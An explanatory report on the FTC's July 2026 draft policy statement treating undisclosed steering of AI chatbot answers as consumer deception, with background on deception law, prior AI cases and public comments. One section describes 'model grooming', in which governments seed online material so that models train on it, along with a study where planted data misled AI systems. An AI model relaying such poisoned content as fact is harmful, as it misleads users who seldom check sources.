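# The FTC's proposed policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems (July 2026)

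## Background: the FTC, deception law and the order behind the proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law across most of the economy. On July 1, 2026, it announced that its commissioners had voted 2-0 to seek public comment on a draft policy statement about artificial intelligence. In the draft, the Commission argues that a company may deceive its customers if it steers an AI system's answers toward an objective that users do not expect, without telling them. It adds that federal law displaces state laws that require such steering where the two conflict, and gives Colorado's AI law as the example. In the announcement (FTC, 2026), Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson tied the project to President Trump's aim of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence".

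The FTC published its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on July 7. The docket had 40 comments by July 20, and the comment period closed on July 31.

In a policy statement, an agency explains how it reads a law and how it plans to enforce it. The statement creates no new duty, so nobody can violate it. If the FTC adopts this one and then wants to act against an AI company, it must still bring a case under the statute and prove deception, and a court need not agree with its reading of the law. The Commission also cannot override a state law by issuing a policy statement. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comment on one.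 Companies still pay attention when an enforcer announces what it is looking for, and the article advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures carefully.

### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee over the dissents of two commissioners. Although the letter is only a policy statement, the Commission still bases its deception cases on it. Under the letter, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions. First, the seller must have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning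 that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

The Commission does not have to find that a seller actually fooled anyone to show that a practice is "likely to mislead." The meaning of an express claim is clear from its words. The Commission can often infer an implied claim from the advertisement as a whole, but sometimes it needs extrinsic evidence, which is evidence from outside the advertisement of what consumers take it to mean, such as a survey. A seller can also mislead by leaving out something that people need to know to avoid a false conclusion. However, the Commission wrote in a footnote, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." It can sometimes presume that an omission leaves buyers with a false belief, but at other times it may need evidence of what they expected.

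The reasonableness requirement protects sellers from outlandish misreadings. In the letter's example, taken from a 1963 case, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery is not liable for their mistake. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, however, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers are generally not liable for puffery, the exaggerated sales talk that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, but context can change that. When one company sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", the Commission held that, amid the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would help persuade people that the antenna was better than its rivals. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline.

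The Commission presumes materiality for express claims, implied claims that the seller meant to make, and information about health, safety or a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose and how well it works. In other cases it may need proof, such as a reliable survey or evidence that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature. A finding of materiality is also a finding that injury is likely, because the Commission reasons that a buyer who would otherwise have chosen differently has lost something.

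The Commission does not have to prove that a seller intended to deceive. Intent matters only because, when a seller meant to convey a particular message, the Commission presumes that consumers could reasonably take it that way and that it mattered to them.

### What an ordinary AI case looks like

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", charging $36 every two months for its general plan. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC identified the central claim as one about performance. DoNotPay advertised that the service operated like a human lawyer, applying the relevant law to a subscriber's own facts and avoiding traps such as filing deadlines.

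To show that this was likely to mislead, the Commission described what subscribers got. A subscriber who had been assaulted could select a "Sue Now" feature. The chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, then for any further questions or concerns. Whatever the subscriber typed next, it gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings. The service then generated a half-page demand letter containing the phrase, a sum of money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly. DoNotPay had built the service partly on a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. None of the service's components had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of law, and the company had hired no attorneys to check the output.

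DoNotPay accompanied the phrase "robot lawyer", which on its own might pass for puffery, with specific claims that a reasonable consumer could take seriously. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and a tool that could find hundreds of legal violations on a small business's website using only an email address. It also warned people against generic templates because "dealing with legal matters without proper knowledge is not a good idea". Its website carried an admiring quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the paper's platform for young writers. Materiality is easy to establish because the claims were largely express and concerned the service subscribers were paying for.

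The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company neither admitted nor denied them. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved 5-0 in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

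Workado's case was simpler because the claim was a number. The company advertised that its detector could tell human writing from machine writing with over 98 percent accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) puts the detector's accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text at around 53 percent, which an FTC official said was no better than a coin toss. The detector did poorly because of its training data. Workado had advertised that the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. In a passage of the complaint that appears in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, the Commission alleged that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose.

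Workado's claim easily meets all three conditions. An express figure needs no interpretation, a reasonable buyer can take "98 percent" at face value, and a detector's accuracy is its central characteristic. It made no difference that Workado had neither built nor trained the model. The Commission also alleged, here and in the DoNotPay case, that the companies lacked adequate evidence when they made their claims, which it could establish without proving the claims false. This is deceptive because an advertiser who states a fact about performance implies that there is a basis for it.

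Workado paid nothing under the FTC's final order, which the commissioners approved 3-0. The order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about its detectors' effectiveness, to email eligible customers about the settlement and to file compliance reports. Once such an order is final, it has the force of law for that company, and each later violation can cost up to $53,088.

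Other cases followed the same pattern. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had overstated how well its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, and judgments of more than $20 million against Click Profit and its co-defendants, who had falsely claimed to use advanced AI. The law firm contrasts these cases with that of Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews in bulk. The FTC obtained an order against Rytr in 2024, with Ferguson dissenting, but withdrew it in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, partly because it burdened innovation. Skadden reads these cases as showing that the Commission still pursued AI companies for false statements about what their products can do, but had largely stopped pursuing them over the capabilities themselves.

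The proposed statement does not fit neatly on either side of that line. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by attorneys at Covington, notes that earlier AI cases were mostly about exaggerated capabilities, whereas the proposal concerns systems designed by their developers to pursue undisclosed objectives. In those earlier cases, the Commission could compare DoNotPay's promises with a half-page letter, and Workado's claimed 98 percent accuracy with a measured 53 percent. A case about steering would probably depend more on implied claims and expectations, and the dispute would be over how a developer shaped a model's answers.

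### How a chatbot's answers take shape

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text a fragment at a time. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. After pre-training, the model can continue almost any passage in almost any voice. It may continue a conspiracy theory as fluently as an encyclopedia entry, because the training favored likely text, which is often but not always true.

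Post-training turns the model into one that answers questions. Developers supply sample answers, have people or other models rate competing answers, and adjust the model toward the highly rated ones. If the raters' instructions favor caution about medical advice, politeness, or refusing to help with weapons, the model learns those habits along with a tendency to answer accurately.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question. Either the developer or a business that builds on the developer's model may write it. A bank, for example, could tell its assistant to discuss only the bank's own products. Users usually don't see the system prompt. Many companies also run filters that block certain answers before they reach the user.

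Falsehoods can enter at any of these stages. Some are hallucinations, false outputs that no one chose and that come from the model's technical limits. Others follow from an instruction, as when a shop uses a system prompt to tell its assistant to deny that a product has known defects. A chatbot's accuracy is partly a product of post-training, so there is no original set of truthful answers for developers to leave alone or alter. That makes the wording of the president's instruction to the FTC harder to apply than it appears.

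### From government purchasing to state law

The instruction grew out of Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order allows federal agencies to procure only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The first principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second requires them not to manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump's leading example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

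Two features of that order bear on the FTC's later proposal: its use of disclosure and its limit to procurement. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt or similar documents. Trump confined the rules to procurement, writing that the federal government should be "hesitant" about regulating how AI models function "in the private marketplace". The FTC's proposal does concern the private marketplace, but the Commission can answer that it would regulate what companies tell their customers, not how models function. BCLP's attorneys also read the draft as more a demand for disclosure than a ban. Still, a company that doesn't want to publish a disclosure would have to change its product,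 so regulating what companies say can also affect how their models function.

On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office turned the purchasing order into contract terms in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, to amend existing contracts where practicable, and to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask how the developer shaped the model's answers through pre-training, post-training, system prompts and filters. It can also ask about any changes the vendor made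 to comply with non-federal rules, which would include foreign laws and Colorado's. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which deals directly with state laws. In its opening section, he wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Section 7 gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to "issue a policy statement" on how the Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement "must explain the circumstances under which" the ban on deception preempts, or displaces, "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

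The section thus presupposes that such circumstances exist, and its title, "Preemption of State Laws Mandating Deceptive Conduct in AI Models", also implies that some state laws require deception. Ferguson could decide how broad the circumstances were, but he had little room to conclude that there were none.

The order's other main parts push in the same direction by different means:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
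- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review of state laws, picking out "onerous" ones. At a minimum these were to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other discretionary grants.
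- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft legislation for a single federal framework. The draft was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or the state's own use of AI.

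The order does not itself invalidate any state law, as Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Its effect depends on the follow-up, which came unevenly. The Justice Department had set up its task force by January 9, 2026. According to Proskauer (2026), the White House announced its legislative framework on March 20 and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year.

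The FTC had issued nothing by its 90-day deadline of March 11, 2026. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) listed the FTC's guidance as one of three tasks due on March 11 that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced. Some observers assumed that the administration had dropped the idea, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. In May, Colorado replaced the law that Trump had singled out. The FTC published its proposal on July 1, sixteen weeks late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal carries out the directive in section 7. Trump had asked for a finished statement, but the Commission published a draft.

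## The Commission's case, step by step

In the draft, the Commission applies the deception test to a claim about what AI systems try to do, whereas its cases against DoNotPay and Workado concerned claims about results. The Commission says AI companies tell the public that their systems try to give the best answer they can. On this reasoning, a company that has quietly trained its system to try for something else has misled its customers, even if nobody can measure how often the system's answers are wrong.

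The Commission bases its case on deception. Trump's order had called for an explanation of how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applied to AI models, but the FTC's abstract in the Federal Register mentions only "deceptive acts or practices". An unfairness case would need different proof, chiefly of a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a close legal reading of the draft, treats unfairness only as a basis the Commission might turn to later.

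### What the companies have promised

The Commission starts from the premise that people use AI systems to get accurate predictions, recommendations or decisions that serve their own goals. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, consumers therefore expect a system to work toward those goals unless someone tells them otherwise.

Next, the Commission points out that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Besides DoNotPay and Workado, it cites its cases against IntelliVision, over facial recognition software, and Evolv, over weapons screening. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, notes that the Commission also cites the withdrawal of its order against Rytr as a sign that it tries not to burden innovation. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the draft, accepts that the deception rules apply to AI as they do to anything else.

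The Commission's argument itself begins on the sixth page. The Commission writes that AI companies market products that "distill all of human knowledge". It says that in presenting these products as problem-solving tools, the companies have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim at "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing from a technology policy think tank that opposes the draft, quotes both passages. It also quotes a line the Commission takes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which described itself as "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable".

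The Commission also quotes two of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic markets its model Claude as trained "to be safe, accurate, and secure". xAI, Elon Musk's company, sells its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". Both lines appear in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two advocacy groups and a third, the Electronic Frontier Foundation. All three want the FTC to withdraw the draft. The Commission's footnotes also contain looser slogans from the three developers, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket".

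"Thinking partner" looks like puffery on its own, and Sayyed argues that much of the quoted language is puffery. But under the 1983 letter, a vague phrase can mislead when it appears among more specific ones, as "electronic miracle" did in the antenna case, and "accurate" is fairly specific. The Commission also attributes only a modest promise to the companies, acknowledging that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". This helps its case, because buyers have less reason to dismiss a promise to try than a boast of perfection. OpenAI's line comes from a 2025 article on why language models hallucinate, so its readers would have seen the promise alongside an explanation of why the models fail.

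The companies' promises differed. Anthropic's statement puts safety before accuracy, so a customer who had read it would have little reason to be surprised if Claude declined a risky request. The three groups argue against the Commission that developers compete on such differences and advertise them. In an actual case, the FTC would probably have to show what one company told its own customers, and rivals' slogans would do little to prove that.

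The Commission also finds the promise in the product itself. It refers to "the inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems", which the American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), quotes in its comment. On this reasoning, anyone who sells a tool for answering questions implies that it is designed to answer them, so a company with no slogans would still have made the representation.

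### What users do with the answers

The Commission next says that people have learned to "trust" AI systems on education, health, finance and personal relationships. It cites Anthropic's research on how people use Claude for personal guidance, including conversations about relationships, personal development and spirituality.

The Commission's main statistic, as Steptoe quotes it, is that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time". The Commission took the figure from a March 2026 *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research, and the column's headline gives it as 91% of users. A share of users is different from a share of occasions, because someone who checks one answer in twenty does fact-check but still accepts most answers unchecked. Either figure would still mean that a great many answers go unchecked.

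The lack of checking makes steering more serious because a steered answer is hard to spot. DoNotPay's subscribers could see that a half-page letter was poor. Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat a rash, or how to divide savings between two funds, sees only one answer and can't compare it with the one the system would have given without steering.

The Commission concludes that users' expectations are "eminently reasonable" and that users "have no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort what they read. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the Commission cites no survey of what users expect, and its critics dispute whether it could prove the expectation in court.

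The Commission's test depends on the objective that the user stated or would reasonably expect, so it covers more than the accuracy named in the draft's title. Accuracy is the usual default, because the Commission writes that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" when people make requests. But a user who asks for a limerick, or for a one-sided speech to practice debating, wants something else, and a system that supplies it has done what the user asked. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, summarizes the theory as steering a model "away from a correct answer" without telling users. That describes the easiest cases well, but the Commission's test is broader because the user's objective may be something other than a correct answer.

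### When steering makes the promise misleading

Under this theory, a company probably deceives its customers when it steers a system "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. The Commission's best-known example is a company that abuses consumers' trust "by training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to a factual question. The Commission suggests that the company might do this to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

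Suppose a student asks a chatbot which ten physicists their peers cited most in the 1920s. The developer believes that universities of the period shut out women and scientists from the colonies, so it has trained the model to rank some members of those groups higher in such lists. Anyone with the citation records can check the correct answer. The developer's advertising promised accuracy, but the student received a different list with no sign that anyone had adjusted it. The developer may well be right about the universities, but that would not help it, because the student did not ask who deserved to be cited.

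The Commission has little evidence that any developer has done this. It cites an April 2026 Fox News article whose headline says an Anthropic employee suggested that "overcorrection" by AI could address historical injustices. Sayyed objects that this is a single secondhand account of someone's remarks, and that an agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims should have a comparable basis for its own. A remark about what AI could do also doesn't prove that a company trained a model to do it. The Commission writes only that a company "could be tempted" to steer in this way, so the example is more useful for defining the offense than for showing that anyone has committed it.

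The reasoning is easier to accept when the hidden motive is money. If a user asks which vacuum cleaner to buy and the chatbot names the brand that pays its developer, the developer has turned advice into an advertisement. Szóka and colleagues oppose the draft but agree that this may be deceptive. They point out that the FTC has long taken the same view of search engines that fail to mark paid results. The vacuum cleaner recommendation and the list of physicists look much alike to the user, because in both cases someone else's purpose shaped the answer and the user had no way of knowing.

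The Commission extends that rule from commercial purposes to ideological ones. Szóka and colleagues would reject this extension because they regard most chatbot answers as non-commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly. Under deception law alone, though, the extension is not large. The 1983 test is whether a seller misled people about something that affects their choices, and hiding a political aim can do that as well as hiding a payment can.

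### Why it is material, and why motive is no defense

The Commission can presume that a claim about a product's purpose is material, and an AI system's objective is very nearly its purpose. A customer who wants a research assistant and gets an advocate has bought a different product. For medical questions, the Commission can also rely on the presumption that health claims are material.

Sayyed accepts that buyers may well care if a developer has built a system to push a hidden agenda instead of answering their questions. He would still require the Commission to prove that they care in each case, since the 1983 letter calls for special caution with implied claims that carry no presumption. He is most concerned about cases where the distortion affects only some answers on contested topics. A bookkeeper who uses a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas might never get a distorted answer, and might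 keep paying for it even after learning that the same model slants its answers about history.

He also faults the Commission for leaving out a passage of the letter about cheap, frequently purchased products that buyers can easily evaluate. Sellers of such products have good reason to be honest, because a disappointed customer doesn't come back, so the Commission looks closely before it brings a case. Many chatbots are cheap and people use them constantly, but it is less clear that people can easily evaluate them. The Commission could cite its own statistic here, since a user who never checks an answer has no reason to be disappointed by it. Sayyed grants that some outputs are harder to judge than others.

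The Commission's argument about motive is stronger. It writes that Section 5 prohibits deceiving consumers, "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". Sayyed calls the principle well settled. The Commission mentions public pressure over politically sensitive answers, the developer's own policy preferences and state law among the reasons a company might have for steering.

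Trump's order was about one motive for suppressing accuracy, which is compliance with state law. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Colorado's revised act as the example. As Arnold & Porter reconstruct the concern, a developer that could be liable when its customers' use of a product has discriminatory results may alter or constrain the product's outputs to reduce that risk. If the changes make the system depart from what users expect and the developer does not tell them, it has deceived them, even if it made the changes to comply with Colorado law.

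Even the three advocacy groups agree that complying with a state law is no defense to breaking a federal one. The Commission also argues that federal law preempts a state law that requires deception, a separate and much more contested claim.

The rule about motive matters less than its place in the draft might suggest. It prevents a company from excusing a deception by citing a good reason, but it does not help show that a deception occurred. If users already expect a hiring tool to follow discrimination law, or if the seller has told them that it does, the adjustment misleads nobody and the seller's reasons are irrelevant.

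### The limits the Commission draws

In footnote 46, the Commission distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations that result from technological limits, and it excludes the latter. If the student's chatbot had invented a physicist, the answer would be worse than the adjusted list, but the error alone would not put the developer in violation of Section 5. Arnold & Porter add that a company could still face legal trouble for misrepresenting how often its system hallucinates. Such a case would resemble Workado's.

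The distinction depends on what caused an answer, not on how wrong it is. Two chatbots could give the student the same incorrect list, one because its developer had adjusted the rankings and the other because its training data were thin. Only the first developer would be at risk. Sayyed calls this a sensible limit and would like the Commission to expand it. Under this limit, the FTC would usually need evidence of what happened during development, since the output alone may not reveal it.

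The Commission also concedes that an AI system will probably pursue several objectives at once, not all of them stated, and that this "will often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations". For example, a chatbot may aim to be accurate, brief and polite, and to suggest that users with chest pain call a doctor. Few users would feel tricked on learning of any of these aims. An objective that a company never announced can therefore violate Section 5 only if reasonable users would not expect it.

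This concession keeps the theory from covering nearly every chatbot on the market, because post-training always instills objectives besides accuracy. It also makes the theory depend heavily on what users expect. Sayyed complains that the Commission offers no workable way to tell which undisclosed objectives defeat those expectations.

In a passage of footnote 40 that the ACLU quotes, the Commission writes that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". A chatbot may therefore refuse to draft a violent threat against a neighbor. The Commission makes a similar allowance for limits that developers impose for cybersecurity, which would presumably cover a refusal to write working malware.

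Sayyed thinks these exceptions may be good policy but do not follow from the theory. He argues that a user whose request runs into an undisclosed safety rule has been steered away from an objective "in the same formal sense" as one who gets an answer shaped by an undisclosed commitment to equity. The Commission's best reply is that people expect safety rules but not commitments to equity, though it would need evidence to show that. The two cases also differ in practice, because a user can usually see a refusal and go elsewhere, while the student with the adjusted list has no reason to look for another.

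Neither exception covers a refusal to produce content that is lawful but unpleasant. According to the ACLU, the Model Spec, a long document OpenAI publishes on how ChatGPT should behave, includes an instruction not to respond "with erotica or gore". Much of that material is legal. OpenAI would have to argue that users already expect the restriction or that it has told them about it. It would have a good argument on the first point, but the second is harder because few customers read the Model Spec.

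In footnote 37, the Commission admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", but adds that forcing a system to put "a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it. Hardly any commercial developer would build such a system, because it would be useless for most of what customers want. The chatbot in the student's case, the Commission's leading example, does not fit that description. It answers most questions straightforwardly and departs from the record on one kind of list. The Commission's example of a clear violation is therefore more extreme than its leading example, and companies are left to guess about less extreme cases.

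### What a company would have to disclose

According to the Commission, a company could keep steering its AI system without deceiving users if it made a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the system will "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". This follows from the deception test, since a user who knows what a system is for has not been misled about it.

The Commission says the disclosure must be adequate to "shift consumer expectations", which come from both the company's advertising and the nature of the product. A disclaimer buried in the terms of service is not enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the draft to mean that a notice users see only once may also be inadequate if later marketing leaves them with the impression that the system gives the best answer possible. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, concludes that companies would have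 to repeat the disclosure.

The more a disclosure "cuts against the reasonable expectations" that users bring from elsewhere, the more "persistent and prominent" it must be. A history chatbot for young children that leaves out the details of massacres might need only a line on its download page, because parents would probably expect the omission. The developer in the physicist example would need a much more prominent disclosure.

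The Commission draws these demands from established cases about headlines and fine print, and Sayyed finds this part of the draft faithful to the 1983 letter. The demands are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a printed advertisement, because a customer may see the headline once and then use the product every day for a year.

Suppose the home page of the student's chatbot promises "accurate answers to any history question", and the fourteenth section of its terms of service includes the sentence "Outputs may reflect our commitment to fairness." That disclosure would almost certainly fail. Hardly anyone would find it, a student who did would not learn from it that the developer changes rankings, and the home page would still promise the opposite. Moving the sentence to the sign-up screen would make it easier to find but would not fix the other two problems.

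Now suppose the developer rewrites the home page to describe a history assistant that highlights overlooked figures, and puts this notice above every list of the kind it adjusts: "We move up scientists whom we think universities of their time overlooked. This ranking does not follow citation counts alone." The notice might be adequate. It appears where the student will read it, each time it applies, and it explains the developer's aim and how that changes the answer, so a student who needs the citation ranking knows to look elsewhere.

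A developer can't be sure its disclosure would pass, because the Commission supplies no model wording. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation complain that the Commission specifies "no content, form, or threshold of sufficiency", so a developer would learn whether its disclosure was good enough only when the FTC decided whether to object. The groups also regard the disclosure as compelled speech that the First Amendment forbids.

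Steptoe suggests that companies that adjust their systems because of a state law display a persistent and prominent notice that the system prioritizes compliance with state law over consumers' expectations of accuracy. Arnold & Porter asks whether a milder notice would be enough, such as one saying that the system's outputs comply with applicable law, including discrimination law. The milder notice looks weak by the FTC's own standard, under which a company must "make clear" that it is prioritizing objectives other than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect. Most people who read that outputs comply with the law would not suspect that the law had changed the answer. Steptoe's notice does tell them, but few companies would want to show it to customers.

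A notice may also have to reach people who never bought the product. Arnold & Porter reads the draft as concerned with the expectations of people a company uses an AI system on, such as its employees. Many businesses also sell tools that run on another developer's model. They can describe the instructions they wrote, but they may not know, and so could not disclose, what objectives the developer instilled during post-training.

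## Who wants the statement adopted, rewritten or withdrawn

Several free-market groups objected to the proposal almost at once, although they might have been expected to welcome it because it was aimed partly at state regulation. On July 2, 2026, the day after the announcement, *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026), published by the news service MLex, reported that even supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the proposal would work. On July 6, the trade publication Inside AI Policy reported pushback from free-market advocates.

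Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Google declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The companies had reasons both to support and to oppose the proposal. It might free them from some state rules, but the Commission also treats AI companies' advertising as a promise that it could enforce.

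News outlets differed on what the proposal was mainly about. PYMNTS's headline focused on political bias in chatbots, while News From The States, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), presented it as more of the administration's pushback against the states. Just after the comment period closed, Broadband Breakfast, in *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026), led with the argument that the FTC was regulating speech unconstitutionally.

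The FTC's docket still listed 40 comments on July 26, before many advocacy groups and think tanks filed theirs on July 30 or 31.

### Adopting the statement and extending it

The proposal's main advocates are the officials who produced it, and their concerns extend beyond the deception of customers. *Comments of the R Street Institute* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026) quotes the FTC's warning that foreign rivals hope to inject "their own companies and values into the marketplace". The FTC argues that American leadership in AI lets Americans feel that the technology respects their values. It also presents state legislatures as a source of unwelcome values. In its announcement, it says Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to advance the state's "ideological objectives".

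xAI is the administration's ally against Colorado. It sued over the original version of the state's AI act, and the federal government joined the challenge, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm and policy center, points out in its comment. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a *Public Comment* for the libertarian Cato Institute, describe xAI's argument. The company says it trained its model to seek "objective truth" and to present facts plainly, whatever their political implications, and that a state may not interfere with that choice.

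This helps the FTC against Colorado but not necessarily against developers. If xAI has a constitutional right to train its model as it chooses, a competitor that trains a model to promote equity can claim the same right.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank in Washington, gave the proposal some of the clearest support it received from outside groups. The FDD calls the draft "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) and asks the Commission to also cover undisclosed foreign influence.

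The FDD is worried about propaganda that reaches AI systems from outside the companies that develop them. It describes a practice called "model grooming", in which a government publishes material online so that developers will train models on it and chatbots will retrieve it. The government then no longer needs many people to read the original article. AI systems tend to favor material that is plentiful, free and widely cited. State outlets publish a great deal, charge nothing and share stories with news organizations in developing countries, so they are well placed for model grooming.

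As evidence that such material gets through, the foundation cites its own March 2026 study, which found state-aligned media overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. It also cites a May 2026 paper in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which by the foundation's account found that models give more favorable coverage to countries with little press freedom. In a third study, from July 2026, researchers planted false data in a dataset. AI systems working from it reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation 6 percent of the time.

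The foundation also argues that users are unlikely to notice the problem themselves. It cites Pew Research Center surveys and browsing research, which found that about half of US adults now use chatbots and that 60 percent read AI summaries in search results. When a summary appeared, people clicked on the sources cited in it only 1 percent of the time.

These findings are better evidence that state media appear in chatbots' answers than that they deceive anyone. A chatbot can cite a state outlet for something true, such as the text of a government announcement. The planted-data experiment, which concerned scientific fraud, shows that AI systems are easy to fool but not that a government has fooled them in this way. The Pew figure is more useful to the FDD, because if hardly anyone opens the sources, a warning has to be in the answer itself for users to see it.

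The FDD asks the Commission to do three things:

- say that hidden influence by an adversarial government can be a material omission under Section 5;
- treat a developer's records of its major data sources as support for its accuracy claims, through guidance and not a new reporting rule;
- say that companies must tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial state's sources.

It compares the last of these to the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which require anyone who recommends a product to disclose a hidden connection to the seller. A user who asks about a border war would get an answer and a note that much of it came from one side's state media.

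This would change the Commission's theory considerably. The draft is about developers who steer their own systems, whereas a developer whose model has absorbed propaganda may not have intended it or even know about it. The FDD addresses this by relying on omissions, since a company can mislead by omission without intending to. But a company can't disclose an influence it hasn't found, which is why the proposed records matter.

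The FDD says its labels would not require anyone to decide whether foreign information is true, but someone would have to decide which governments are adversaries. The foundation names Qatar and Turkey, a NATO member, alongside China, Russia and Iran as countries that try to shape AI answers. The Commission could not impose the labels through a nonbinding policy statement.

### Keeping half of it

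Sayyed ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from May 2018 to January 2021 and filed his comment in a personal capacity. He accepts the core principle that a company can deceive consumers when its system's design differs materially from what it has told them. He thinks the Commission's existing policy statements are flexible enough to deal with that. If the Commission wants a new one anyway, he asks for eight changes:

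1. Examine what each company actually promised instead of attributing one implied promise to the whole industry.
2. Prove what consumers expect, and prove that a hidden objective matters to them wherever the law does not already presume it.
3. Apply the disclosure principle to every kind of undisclosed objective, or give evidence for treating some differently.
4. Limit the theory to claims and omissions that someone can check objectively, leaving out the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice and creative work.
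5. Delete the preemption analysis and say only that compliance with state law does not excuse deception.
6. Keep and expand the exclusion for hallucinations, and make clear that ordinary balancing of objectives, safety training and refusals under disclosed policies are lawful.
7. Acknowledge that sellers of cheap, frequently used and easily compared services already have a commercial reason to be honest.
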